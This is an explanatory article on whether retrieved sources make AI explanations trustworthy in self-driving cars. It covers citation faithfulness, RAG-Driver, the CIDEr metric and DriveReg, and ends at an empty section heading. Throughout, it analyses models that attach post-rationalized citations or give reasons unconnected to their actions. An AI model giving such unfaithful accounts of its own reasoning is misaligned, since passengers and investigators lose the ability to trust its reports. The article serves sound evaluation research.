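# Do retrieved sources make AI explanations more trustworthy in self-driving cars and other safety-critical uses?

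## What is a retrieval-grounded justification, and what would make it trustworthy?

A retrieval-grounded justification is the text an AI system produces to justify an answer or action after a search has added outside evidence to its input. The evidence might be a medical guideline, a court ruling, a paragraph of traffic law or the record of an earlier drive. Developers add the search hoping to make the output more accurate, and they often display the sources so that readers can check them. In a self-driving car, the justification gives passengers, engineers and crash investigators an account of why the car did what it did. How far they can trust that account depends on how the system produced it, which they cannot tell from the text alone.

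An imaginary self-driving car in Austin, Texas, comes up to a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. The car brakes, waits, and shows its passenger the message "Stopping because Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals", with a link to the statute. A driver who fails to stop in that situation does violate the Texas Transportation Code, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's page on a January 2026 incident in Austin involving the robotaxi company Waymo. Real driverless cars have had trouble following this rule. Waymo told regulators in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*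 (2026).

### Where the words and the driving come from

The sentence on the screen comes from a language model, a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, which come to store whatever the model can state without looking anything up. Researchers call this parametric memory. A model trained on enough web pages about school buses can write the sentence above without consulting a statute. It can also write a fluent sentence that is false, which researchers call hallucination. And its weights don't change when a legislature amends the law.

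Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds documents to a model's input before it writes. According to *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025), Facebook introduced the method under that name in 2020. The survey represents ordinary generation as y = f(x), where the model computes an output y from an input x. RAG adds a function that searches an outside collection, and the model computes y from both x and the search results. In the simplest version, software joins the retrieved passages to the question and the model processes them together. The survey also describes designs that feed the retrieved material into the model's internal states or use it to adjust the final word probabilities. In all of these designs, the model keeps its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training. Most of the difficulty with cited explanations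 arises because the model can draw on both a retrieved statute and remembered web pages for every word of its answer.

Retrieved material can also be worked examples, such as a few earlier traffic scenes, each with the action a driver took and the reason for it. Language models can often learn a pattern from examples in the input and apply it to a new case without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The research system RAG-Driver uses retrieved driving scenes in this way. An example can influence an output without supporting any particular sentence in it, so "the source supports the statement" has a looser meaning for a retrieved scene than for a statute.

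A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and text and produces both language and a planned path or control signals. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as a = H(F(x)). The input x combines views from perhaps six to eight cameras, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", the car's own speed and steering angle, and sometimes points from a laser scanner. The backbone F, a large vision-language model, fuses these inputs into one internal representation, which the action head H converts into an action a. The action can be a trajectory, meaning a series of future positions (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake. For the car in Austin, the points of a good trajectory bunch together and end short of the bus.

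### Trust, and whether the system merits it

A passenger's trust in a self-driving car is distinct from the car's trustworthiness, and either can exist without the other. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines both in terms of a contract, which means any stated expectation about what a system will do. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract if they believe the model can fulfill it and accept being vulnerable if it does not. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can actually fulfill it.

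The school-bus case involves at least two contracts, so it helps to specify which one is at stake. A passenger may trust the car to stop for school buses. The passenger, or an investigator after a crash, may also trust the screen to report why the car stopped. A car could stop for every school bus for ten years while its screen showed reasons that had no connection to the braking, or it could drive poorly and still display its reasons accurately.

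Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They suggest testing this by measuring people's trust in a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, it was based on something else, such as a polished interface. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study in explainable AI (XAI), describes the goal as appropriate reliance, where people rely on a system about as much as its capability merits. Overreliance means accepting outputs that are wrong. Much of the research still measures trust with a single overall self-report, which cannot distinguish a good explanation from a persuasive one.

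Jacovi, Miller and colleagues suggest that a model merits more trust when its visible reasoning matches what the user considers good reasoning. They compare this to a doctor who seems more trustworthy for citing studies. The patient need not understand the studies, as long as they are respectable and agree with what the doctor says. But the researchers also require that the user understand the model's *true* reasoning process. A list of studies does not establish even a doctor's true reasoning, because a doctor who prescribes from habit and looks up the literature afterwards can give the same list as one who read it first.

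An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judges can assess only plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would come to prefer the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

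Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, contend that work on language models has favoured plausibility, which is also what most evaluations of these models' self-explanations measure. They worry that a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation from a diagnostic aid without checking it may choose the wrong treatment. The line on the car's screen would pass any plausibility test, because almost everyone who has learned to drive would find it convincing with or without the link.

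### When a citation is faithful

A cited source brings in a further property, citation correctness, which means that the source supports the statement it accompanies. Anyone can check this by reading the two side by side, with no access to the model. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, argue that this check is necessary and falls short. Let s be a statement the model generated, c the full claim that s expresses, and A the set of documents that the search retrieved. A citation linking s to a document a is faithful if

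1. a is in A, so the search really did supply it;
2. a supports c;
3. a had a causal effect on c.

The distinction between s and c is needed because models tend to attach citations to fragments. In one of the paper's examples, the citation follows the word "tallest", and the reader has to work out that the claim compares emperor penguins with all other penguins. On the car's screen, the claim is that Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus in this condition, and a passage that merely contains the words "school bus" does not support it.

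Suppose the search retrieves the right section of the Transportation Code and the model writes its sentence from that text. The citation is correct, and it is also faithful, because the sentence would change to match if an engineer edited the retrieved section so that it required drivers to slow to ten miles an hour and pass.

Now suppose the search retrieves the same section, but the model produces the sentence from parametric memory and then adds the link because the section agrees with it. The screen would look exactly the same as before, but the engineer's edit would not change the sentence. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

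Wrong citations are easier to catch. If the link leads to the section on speed limits near schools, the citation is wrong even though the statement is true and the car was right to stop. A document can also influence a statement without supporting it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany, where a passage saying that Bonn is no longer the capital could help lead a model to "Berlin", even though the passage doesn't say that Berlin is the capital. In Austin, a retrieved photograph of cars waiting behind a bus could influence the statement in the same way.

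Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) had already distinguished support from influence in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They call a source corroborative if it supports an output and contributive if it helped produce it. Their contributive sources are mostly training documents. So a sentence that a model writes from memory also has sources, but no search retrieved them and the screen cannot link to them.

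A passenger who only wants to know the law has no reason to mind if the system found the statute after writing its explanation, as long as the statute says what the screen says. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) disagree in *Cited but Unused*, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. That seems too strong for a statute, which confirms what the law is no matter who found it or when. Their argument is much better when the question is about the system. If a model picks a source to match a sentence it has already written, the two will almost inevitably agree, so their agreement is no evidence that the system consults the law.

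People still draw that inference, and they rely on it in the cases that matter most. A passenger who sees the link will assume that the car follows local law and will adjust when it enters a state with a different rule for divided roads, or when Texas amends its code. A system that writes from memory will keep stating the old rule. Its citations pass every correctness check until the law changes, so those checks cannot reveal the problem in advance. The problem is slightly different in medicine. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes a system that produces a drug interaction from its training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. Readers who cannot follow the technical document can judge the answer only by the document's reputation, even though the answer did not come from that document.

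The causal condition is the hard part of the definition to apply, and Wallat and colleagues concede that it is somewhat abstract. They offer two tests that a faithful citation should pass. Adding irrelevant documents should not change which source the model cites, provided the answer stays the same. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should change either the statement or how the model arrives at it. The engineer's edit to the statute is an example of the second test, which is counterfactual because the tester changes a single input and observes the output.

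The words "or the way the model arrives at it" allow for the possibility that a model uses the statute when it is sound, falls back on memory when the edited version looks wrong, and writes the same sentence both times. Abbas and colleagues, whose measurements rely on edits of this kind, acknowledge that a model can use a passage and still resist a change to it. A single unchanged sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the passage it cited. Jacovi and Goldberg's general advice on explanations applies here, which is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

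### Answer first, or evidence first

A retrieved source can shape an answer only if the model receives it before answering. In what researchers call generate-then-retrieve, the model answers from parametric memory alone, and a search then looks for documents that agree. The Texas statute cannot have influenced a sentence that was complete before the search began. Such a system can find excellent corroboration, which may be useful to a careful reader, but its links don't show where the sentence came from.

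Other systems retrieve documents, let the model read them and write an unsourced answer, and then run another search to find citations for the finished text. Here the statute may well have shaped the sentence, but the citation comes from the later search, which runs independently of the first and may select a different document, such as a police department's web page with a neater wording of the rule. Wallat and colleagues call this arrangement, like generate-then-retrieve, unfaithful by design. The later search could happen to find the passage the model had used, but it would do so because the texts matched, whether or not the model had used that passage.

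In the remaining order, the system retrieves documents first, and the model then writes the answer and its citations together. Of the three orders, this is the only one in which the model could cite a document because it used that document. This isn't guaranteed, because the model still has its parametric memory and can write a familiar rule without drawing on the retrieved passage. The model also predicts citation markers as it does any other text, so it can become good at citing passages that match its sentences, whether or not the sentences came from those passages.

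There is some evidence that this happens. Van Dort and Heuss traced the decision to cite inside one fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that it relied on shallow cues, such as a name appearing in both the document and the question. They conclude that the citing process can run alongside the answering process without depending on it. Wallat and colleagues found signs of frequent post-rationalization in a commercial model built for cited answers. They propose that when a statement comes from parametric memory, the system should omit the citation or list "model memory" as the source. Either would look less impressive on the car's screen than a statute, but would be more informative to an investigator. But the system would have to detect which of its statements come from memory, which is hard to establish.

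### From the statute to the brakes

For a question-answering system, the text is the product. A car's product is its motion, and the text accompanies it. So a driving justification has a longer causal chain to live up to:

scene → retrieved evidence → justification → action

The word "because" on the screen suggests to the passenger that the scene (a bus, red lights) prompted the search, the search returned the statute, the statute shaped the justification, and the justification shaped the car's trajectory. For this to be true, two links have to hold. The first, from evidence to justification, is what Wallat and colleagues define as citation faithfulness. Their definition doesn't cover the second, from justification to action, because they were writing about answers to questions.

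The model can choose an action without using the sentence it displays. The cameras feed the same backbone that drives the action head, so a model trained on many examples of human drivers stopping behind flashing red lights can brake from the image alone. The retrieved statute can also affect the action without the sentence, because once it is in the input, it can change the backbone's internal representation, which the action head uses. The statute might then make the car brake harder or sooner while the sentence on the screen contributes nothing.

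Whether an explanation can affect the car's action depends on the model's design. Hu and colleagues distinguish end-to-end designs, in which one model handles perception, reasoning and planning, from dual-system designs, in which a slower vision-language model guides a separate planner. Some end-to-end models write their actions as text, one token at a time. Each token depends only on the ones before it, so the explanation can affect the action only if it comes first. Other end-to-end models compute steering values or waypoints with a separate numerical head. In those models, the explanation and the trajectory may share a common cause without the explanation affecting the trajectory.

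A dual-system car can pass a written rationale to its planner, which makes the connection between them easier to see. Hu and colleagues say this design improves interpretability. But some dual-system cars pass numerical signals instead of words, and the planner may depart from either kind of guidance to keep the path physically feasible and safe.

The definition of a faithful citation misses one case. The search finds the right section of the statute, the model writes its sentence from that section, and an edit to the section would change the sentence, so the citation meets every part of the definition. But the car brakes because of the pattern of red lights in the image, and would have braked the same way if the sentence had said the road was clear. The sentence is correct but did not cause the braking. A passenger who concludes that the car stops for buses because it applies the statute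 is wrong, and may be badly surprised when a bus's lights are half hidden behind a truck, because the car could drive past while the screen shows the correct rule.

The opposite failure is also possible. A sentence may really govern the car's trajectory while its citation is post-rationalized, meaning that the model produced the rule from memory and attached the source afterward. An amendment to the traffic code would then change neither the explanation nor the car's braking.

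The two links need separate tests. An engineer can test the link from evidence to justification by editing the statute and checking whether the justification changes. To test the link from justification to action, the engineer holds the images and the statute fixed, replaces the justification with one that says to proceed, and checks whether the trajectory changes. Editing the statute while holding the justification fixed shows whether the evidence also affects the action directly. If a car drives better after its developers add retrieval, the retrieved material may have improved the driving through this direct route, so the improvement is not evidence that the justification is faithful.

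It is not obvious that designers should want the explanation to control the brakes, because a car that stops for children whatever its language model writes seems safer than one whose braking depends on that text. Designers who keep the two separate can still cite the statute if they word the explanation differently. "Stopped for a school bus with flashing lights. Texas law requires this" reports what the car detected and what the rule is, and the second sentence only needs a correct citation. "Stopping because Texas law requires it" is a causal claim about the car, and it is true only if both links hold.

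## How does a driving system explain itself from remembered driving scenes?

A driving system can also base its explanation for an action, such as slowing down, on a similar earlier scene where a driver did the same and someone wrote down why. *RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. Its system, built mostly at the University of Oxford, takes in a short dashcam video and a record of the car's recent motion. A search finds two earlier clips that resemble the current one and adds them to the input, along with the explanations people wrote for them. The system then describes what the car is doing, explains why, and predicts the car's speed and course at the next step.

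The researchers added the memory mainly to help the system handle unfamiliar roads. Driving videos with written explanations are scarce and expensive to make, and a model trained on one country's streets does badly on another's. Retraining a large model for each new place is expensive and can erase what the model learned before. The memory adds examples to the model's input instead, which requires no retraining.

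### Inside RAG-Driver

The system receives each video clip as eight frames. A pretrained video encoder turns them into 2,048 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and a small network called a projector converts these into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna 1.5, has 7 billion parameters and processes the converted video like text. The researchers trained the projector on 3 million captioned videos, then trained the system on about 16,000 question-and-answer pairs about driving. The control signals are also text, so the model writes a speed of "2.42" the same way it writes a word.

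The memory holds clips from BDD-X, a dataset of dashcam videos with human-written explanations. Each entry contains the human explanation, 28 numbers describing the car's motion, and a vector representing the video. *X-Blocks* (2026) counts 16,392 explanations in the version of BDD-X used for RAG-Driver. They average 13.8 words for the action and the reason together.

To make the memory searchable, another small network merges the video vector and the motion data into a single vector for each clip. The researchers trained it with a triplet loss, which compares three clips at a time:

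L(a, p, n) = max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + m, 0)

Here a is an anchor clip, p is a clip that should be close to it, n is a clip that should be far from it, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two vectors. The margin m is 0.5. If p is 0.4 from the anchor and n is 0.6 from it, the loss is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3, and training pulls p closer and pushes n away. Once n is at least 0.5 farther from the anchor than p is, the loss is zero and training on these three clips no longer moves them.

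Yuan and colleagues used the human-written explanations to decide which clips should be close together, since the formula doesn't specify this. They compared the texts using TF-IDF, a standard measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight, and treated two clips as similar if people had described them in similar words. A new scene has no human text, so the search uses its video and motion data. But the distances come from a network that learned to predict which scenes people would explain alike.

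For each new scene, the search computes the cosine similarity between the scene's vector s and every stored vector sᵢ, which is s · sᵢ / (‖s‖‖sᵢ‖), and retrieves the two most similar scenes. A third example would not fit within Vicuna's limited input length.

Each of the two examples contains the old clip, its motion data, questions about what the car is doing and why, and the human answers. The current scene follows in the same format, and the model writes the action, then the reason, then the control signal (the next speed and course). The reason can therefore influence the control signal but not the action sentence, which is already complete.

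The retrieved examples can influence all three outputs. Yuan and colleagues show this with a simplified version of attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different parts of its input. In their version, the output is (W₀ + ΔW)q, where q comes from the input being processed, W₀ depends only on the current scene, and ΔW is a sum with one term for each retrieved example. So adding an example acts like a small training step. The derivation applies to both the words and the control numbers, but it doesn't show how much an example contributed to any particular reason.

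RAG-Driver's justifications are closer to commentary on someone else's driving than to an account of its own, because a human was driving in every BDD-X video. When the model is prompted to explain why the car is slowing, it explains something that person has already done. Its own driving decision is the speed and course it predicts afterwards.

### Who wrote the reasons

For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) collected explanations from people who watched driving videos, not from the drivers themselves. They hired workers familiar with US driving rules through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers watched videos of about 40 seconds, which they could pause and rewind, and imagined being a driving instructor. They described what the driver was doing and, separately, why. The collection covers 6,984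 videos and more than 77 hours of driving.

These workers could not know the drivers' reasons. The camera sat behind the front mirror, so they could not see what the driver saw in the side mirrors or know whether a passenger had just asked to be let out. Kim and colleagues call the explanations "post-hoc rationalizations", but defend them because visible evidence usually points to the typical cause, as a right-turn sign does for a right turn. That defence is fair for ordinary traffic, where a car slowing towards a red light is almost certainly slowing because of the light. It is weaker for the unusual stops that a crash investigator would ask about.

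*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) uses 9.5 hours of driving in London with commentary the driver spoke during the drive. The driver has access to reasons that a viewer lacks, but these would still be a human's reasons, not a neural network's.

Kim and colleagues also built a system that explained its own driving model. The driving model learns to give some regions of the image more weight than others, and the researchers compared three explanation generators. The first chose its own regions, the second was trained to favour the driving model's regions, and the third had to use exactly those regions. Human judges rated the explanations correct in 64.0%, 66.0% and 62.4% of 250 clips respectively. The third generator, which was tied most closely to the driving model, did worst, but only by a few clips. The judges compared sentences with videos, so they could not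 credit a generator for using the same evidence as the driving model.

### What the scores measure

On BDD-X, RAG-Driver's justifications score 109.1 on a measure called CIDEr. Yuan and colleagues report 102.7 for DriveGPT4, an earlier system that also uses a large language model to produce explanations and control signals but has no memory to search.

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed the measure for image captions. It breaks a sentence into every run of one, two, three and four words, and gives a run more weight if it is rare in the dataset. For each length n, the weights form a vector gⁿ. The score compares a generated sentence c with m human reference sentences s₁ to sₘ:

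CIDEr = ¼ Σₙ (1/m) Σⱼ cos(gⁿ(c), gⁿ(sⱼ))

A variant in the same paper, CIDEr-D, penalises repetition and differences in length, and multiplies the result by 10. Kim and colleagues report CIDEr-D as a percentage, so a sentence identical to its only reference scores about 1,000, and a score above 100 can still be far from perfect.

CIDEr compares only words. "Because the light turned red" and "because the light turned green" share four of their five words, in the same order, but give opposite reasons. "Since the signal changed" might be a good paraphrase of either, but it shares only the word "the" with them. Vedantam and colleagues found that scores became more reliable with more references, and they collected 50 sentences for each image, whereas a BDD-X clip normally has one. They also warned that the sentence people like best is often not the most human-like one, and CIDEr measures human-likeness.

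In Kim and colleagues' checks on BDD-X, when two workers had explained roughly the same stretch of video, their reasons scored 97.49 against each other, while randomly chosen reasons scored 28.39. RAG-Driver's 109.1 comes from a different set of clips, so it does not mean that the system explains driving better than people do. A score in that range is about what one worker's guess at the driver's reasons gets when compared with another's.

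The 6.4-point lead over DriveGPT4 is also weak evidence for retrieval, because differences in test conditions may change scores by much more than that. In the final version of *DriveGPT4*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report 98.71 for their system, after removing BDD-X samples whose text did not fit the recorded control signals. A third system, ADAPT, scores 80.00 in their tests and 102.6 in Yuan and colleagues' tests, a difference of more than 20 points.

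The test on unfamiliar roads used 58 question-and-answer pairs from London, narrated by a professional driving instructor, while the memory held only American clips. Justifications scored 17.1 with retrieved examples and 4.7 without them. The relative gain is large, but the test was very small, and 17.1 is still a poor score, lower than the 28.39 for randomly chosen reasons within BDD-X. Part of that gap may come from differences in phrasing between a British instructor and American online workers, which would lower the CIDEr score.

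None of these numbers measures whether a justification is faithful. Yuan and colleagues write that their training aligns the text with control signals "to enable faithful introspective explanation provision", but their text scores, including BLEU and METEOR, measure only how closely the output resembles what an onlooker wrote. The scores don't measure trust either, since no passenger took part.

The system was also far from ready for use in a car. Each inference took about 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 55 metres. Yuan and colleagues tested its control signals against recordings and did not let it drive, even in a simulator, so its errors had no effect on the next scene.

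### Better driving or better text?

The most informative results come from Yuan and colleagues' comparisons of different versions of their own system. The errors in the table are root mean square errors, a kind of average that gives large mistakes extra weight.

| Retrieved examples | Justification CIDEr | Course error (degrees) | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 5.61 | 0.67 |
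| Found by video similarity alone | 83.1 | 5.61 | 0.78 |
| One, found by the trained search | 99.3 | 4.15 | 0.75 |
| Two, found by the trained search | 109.1 | 4.48 | 0.69 |

With two examples from the trained search, the justification score rises by 85% and the course error falls by 20%, but the speed error does not improve. Retrieval therefore helps somewhat with steering and far more with the text.

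The speed result matters because most of the explanations are about speed. In Kim and colleagues' word counts, "stop" and "slow" are the most common words in the action descriptions, with 6,879 and 6,122 uses, compared with 1,912 for "turn". So retrieval greatly improves the wording of reasons for stopping and slowing, but it does not improve the prediction of speed.

The table shows that explanations can improve when driving does not. Examples found by video similarity raised the justification score by 24 points, while the course error stayed the same and the speed error grew. Going from one example to two improved the text again but made the steering slightly worse. In both cases, a passenger who judged the driving by the quality of the explanations would have wrongly concluded that it had improved. Part of this may be because the model already receives the car's recent speeds, which leaves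 little error for an example to remove.

Comparing RAG-Driver with DriveGPT4 hides this pattern. RAG-Driver's speed error is 0.69, against 1.09 for DriveGPT4, and Yuan and colleagues partly credit the retrieved examples for its better control predictions. But their own model had a lower speed error, 0.67, without examples. Retrieval can account for the better steering, because without examples the model's steering error was larger than DriveGPT4's 4.57 degrees.

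Even the gain in the text is hard to attribute, because the version without examples had none during training either. The top and bottom rows of the table therefore compare two differently trained models. When the researchers gave examples to a model that had not trained with them, it produced random strings. They did not take the model trained with examples and remove or swap them at test time, which would show how far its justifications depend on those examples.

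### Borrowing a reason from a look-alike scene

Yuan and colleagues print a sample prompt that shows how a justification can come from memory. In the retrieved clip, the car moves forward and then stops, and the reason a human gave is "Because traffic has stopped in front." The expected answer for the current scene repeats both the action description and the reason word for word, so a model could get full marks on both by copying.

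One sample can't show how often copying happens, but the design encourages it. The search learned to retrieve clips whose explanations use the same words as the one the model should write. The language model then trained on prompts containing those clips, where copying would often have been a good strategy. CIDEr also rewards copying, because it scores the answer with the same kind of rarity-weighted word overlap that defined similarity for the search.

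Kim and colleagues had already measured how well copied reasons score. They took 165 clips for which two workers had written identical descriptions of the action, such as "the car slows down". When they paired each clip with a reason from a different video that had the same action description, the copied reasons scored 136.72. The reasons the second worker wrote about the correct video scored 200.72. Looking at the scene therefore helps a good deal, but reasons copied from other videos still earn about two-thirds of the score.

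A reason borrowed from a remembered scene is harmless when both scenes have the same cause, such as stopped traffic ahead, but it can mislead when the scenes look alike and the causes differ. Suppose the car in Austin stops behind a school bus with flashing lights, and the search returns a clip of a car stopping behind a bus in a traffic jam. The model may then write "because traffic has stopped in front". The car has done the right thing and the reason sounds sensible, but an engineer reading the log would not learn whether the system had detected the flashing lights, which it would need to do if the next school bus were stopped on an otherwise empty road.

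The system could retrieve a worse precedent for the car in Austin. One annotation published by Kim and colleagues describes a car moving into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". That move may have been legal where it happened, but in Austin the annotation would supply a fluent, human-written reason for driving around the bus.

In the traffic-jam case, the clip is evidence only that a driver once stopped and that an observer thought traffic was the cause. Only the current scene can show whether traffic is the cause now. If a screen displayed the old clip beside the explanation, the resemblance between the scenes might make a wrong reason more convincing to the passenger.

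Yuan and colleagues report a London scene where the car slows down and the model's explanation cites a stop sign that does not exist. They suspect that the small model learned a false association from limited training data. A retrieved clip with a stop sign could cause the same mistake, and anyone with access to the prompt could check for this by reading the two examples.

Later work confirms that visual resemblance is a poor guide for choosing scenes. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriver-RAG*, note that two images of the same junction can be nearly identical except for the colour of the traffic light. Their system describes each scene as a graph of vehicles, lanes, signs and signals, and retrieves scenes whose graphs have a similar structure. In a simulator where the model's actions affected what happened next, the driving score was 85.14 without retrieval, 86.65 with examples chosen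 by visual similarity, and 89.12 with examples chosen by graph. This is better evidence than RAG-Driver's that remembered scenes can improve driving, but the system outputs only a path and speeds and doesn't explain its decisions.

### What later systems remember

Several newer systems still retrieve remembered scenes but no longer give written reasons. *RAD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retrieves the single most similar scene from a store of 20,000, along with the manoeuvre the car made there. A vision-language model then chooses a manoeuvre for the current scene, such as "slow down" or "change lane to the left". For the best model, retrieval raised the share of exact matches with the recorded manoeuvre from 34.8% to 41.0%. It slightly worsened the results of one of the smaller models when that model had no special training for the task. RAD gives no reasons for its choices, so it offers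 no justification that could be checked for faithfulness.

In *DriveVLA-M0*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store scenes in which their base model planned badly. When the system encounters a similar scene, it retrieves these failures and briefly retrains part of its planner on the expert driver's path before choosing a trajectory. They search separately by road layout and by surrounding traffic because they found that ordinary vision-language similarity can return scenes that match in meaning but not in structure. The retrieved scenes change the planner directly, without a written explanation as an intermediate step.

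Li, Li and colleagues (2026) do aim at explanation in *RAG-SafeAdapt*. Their system combines text and image retrieval with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for matters such as safe following distance. They tested it on BDD-X and other datasets, and their abstract reports better explainability, greater transparency and a collision rate of 0.35%, but doesn't mention a test of faithfulness.

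A driving system can also remember the current drive instead of past ones. In *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the University of Illinois, argue that examples from past drives don't help a car keep track of what has just happened around it. Their system, AD-Memo, writes short notes about important objects as it drives and uses them as part of its later input. The notes cover roughly the last 10 seconds, long enough to record who arrived first at an all-way stop.

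A justification built on such notes would be easier to check than one built on a look-alike scene. If the car waits because "the white van arrived first", an investigator can look for the van in the recording of the same drive. In training, Yan and colleagues reward a note based on how close the later planned paths come to a human driver's and whether the system can answer a question about the drive at the end. This encourages the model to write notes that help it drive, but it doesn't guarantee that a given note affected a given stop, because the model can also rely on its cameras.

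Yan and colleagues call the memory explainable, meaning that people can read it. They mainly report better driving, better answers to questions about the scene, and notes that other models can use. Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues likewise judge their systems by manoeuvres and driving scores, and do not test an explanation.

Existing counterfactual tests could be adapted to a system like RAG-Driver. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) edits the objects that a model's explanation mentions, in images that include driving scenes, and often finds that the model's responses do not fit the edited image. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) replaces a driving model's decision sentence with one from another scene and measures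 the effect on the trajectory. For RAG-Driver, the test would keep the retrieved clip and change only the human reason attached to it, for example from stopped traffic to a red light. If the system then cited a red light on a road with no traffic lights, its reason would have come from the memory rather than the road.

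## How does a driving system cite traffic law for what it does?

A traffic law can support a justification more directly than a remembered scene can, because a statute contains the rule and anyone can look it up. Applying the law is the hard part. The system has to find, among thousands of provisions, the one that governs this stretch of road, and correctly identify the facts that make it apply, such as the number on a sign or the type of line between two lanes.

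*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaDA, a system that adapts a driving plan to local traffic rules. Suppose a driver from California plans to turn right at a red light in New York City. The language model GPT-4 picks one or two keywords from the plan and the situation, and software pulls the paragraphs containing them from the local driver handbook. GPT-4 then rewrites the plan, in this case to wait unless a sign permits the turn.

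Twenty-four people rated eight such instructions with the relevant law in front of them. They rated the instruction as strictly following the law in 70.3% of judgments and as very or extremely helpful in 82.8%, so some people must have found an instruction very or extremely helpful without finding that it strictly followed the law.

### DriveReg: what the law requires and what the manual advises

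*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DriveReg, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, that searches statutes as well as handbooks. A vision-language model first receives the camera images and the car's intended direction (left, right or forward). It describes the road layout, then the signs, lane markings and road users that matter for the manoeuvre, and writes a short search query.

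The search covers documents for the city, which for Boston are the city's traffic rules, Massachusetts law, the state driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten unwritten driving norms. Software converts the query and every paragraph into vectors that represent their meaning and keeps the paragraphs closest to the query, provided their similarity is at least 0.28. It then splits these paragraphs into sentences and returns the five that best match the query.

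GPT-4o receives the scene description, the retrieved sentences and a list of candidate actions. For a left turn, the candidates are turning at the current speed, while accelerating and while slowing down. The model discards rules that don't apply and sorts the rest into binding rules and safety guidelines. It then gives each action two marks. The compliance mark l_c(a) is 1 if the action breaks no binding rule, and the safety mark l_s(a) is 1 if it follows the guidelines as well. The output is the set of actions that pass both checks,

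A* = {a : l_c(a) = 1 and l_s(a) = 1},

with a short explanation of each mark that refers to the rules. Accelerating towards an empty crosswalk in Boston, for example, comes out as compliant but not safe. The distinction matters for the wording of a justification, because "the law requires this" is a stronger claim than "the driver's manual advises this".

To test the system, Cai and colleagues built a dataset of 500 scenarios from Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles. Of these, 140 use photographs from real drives and 360 use written descriptions. The written scenarios include 100 ordinary cases from each city and 20 hard ones, which involve local peculiarities or at least three rules at once. The table gives the accuracy of the marks on the written scenarios, averaged over the three cities.

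| System | Compliance, ordinary | Safety, ordinary | Compliance, hard | Safety, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without rules | 91% | 94% | 86% | 88% |
| GPT-4o with retrieved rules | 93% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| DriveReg | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |

Retrieval helps most with legal compliance in hard cases, where it adds nine points. DriveReg adds four more by giving GPT-4o worked examples and having it reason step by step. On photographs, DriveReg's compliance accuracy was 94% in Boston, 95% in Los Angeles and 91% in Singapore, four to eight points higher than that of GPT-4o without rules.

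These scores count correct marks on actions and are weak evidence about the citations. GPT-4o gets 91% of the ordinary compliance marks right from memory, so in most ordinary cases a reader would see a correct mark beside a correct citation whether or not the model had used the rule. Cases where the rule changes the mark are more informative. In an earlier version of the work, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4o alone judged it illegal to pass a stopped school bus on a divided road, but reversed its judgment when given the Massachusetts handbook's rule. The retrieved text clearly mattered in that case, but they did not run the stricter test of altering a rule and checking whether the mark changed to match.

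DriveReg has also run in a car in Los Angeles, but a human drove and the system had no control. It took about 2 seconds per decision when it wrote out its reasoning and about 1 second when it gave only the marks. An engineer who wanted both the faster mode and a full explanation for the passenger would have to generate the explanation after the decision, which makes post-rationalization more likely.

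### DriveMCP: keeping a record of the facts

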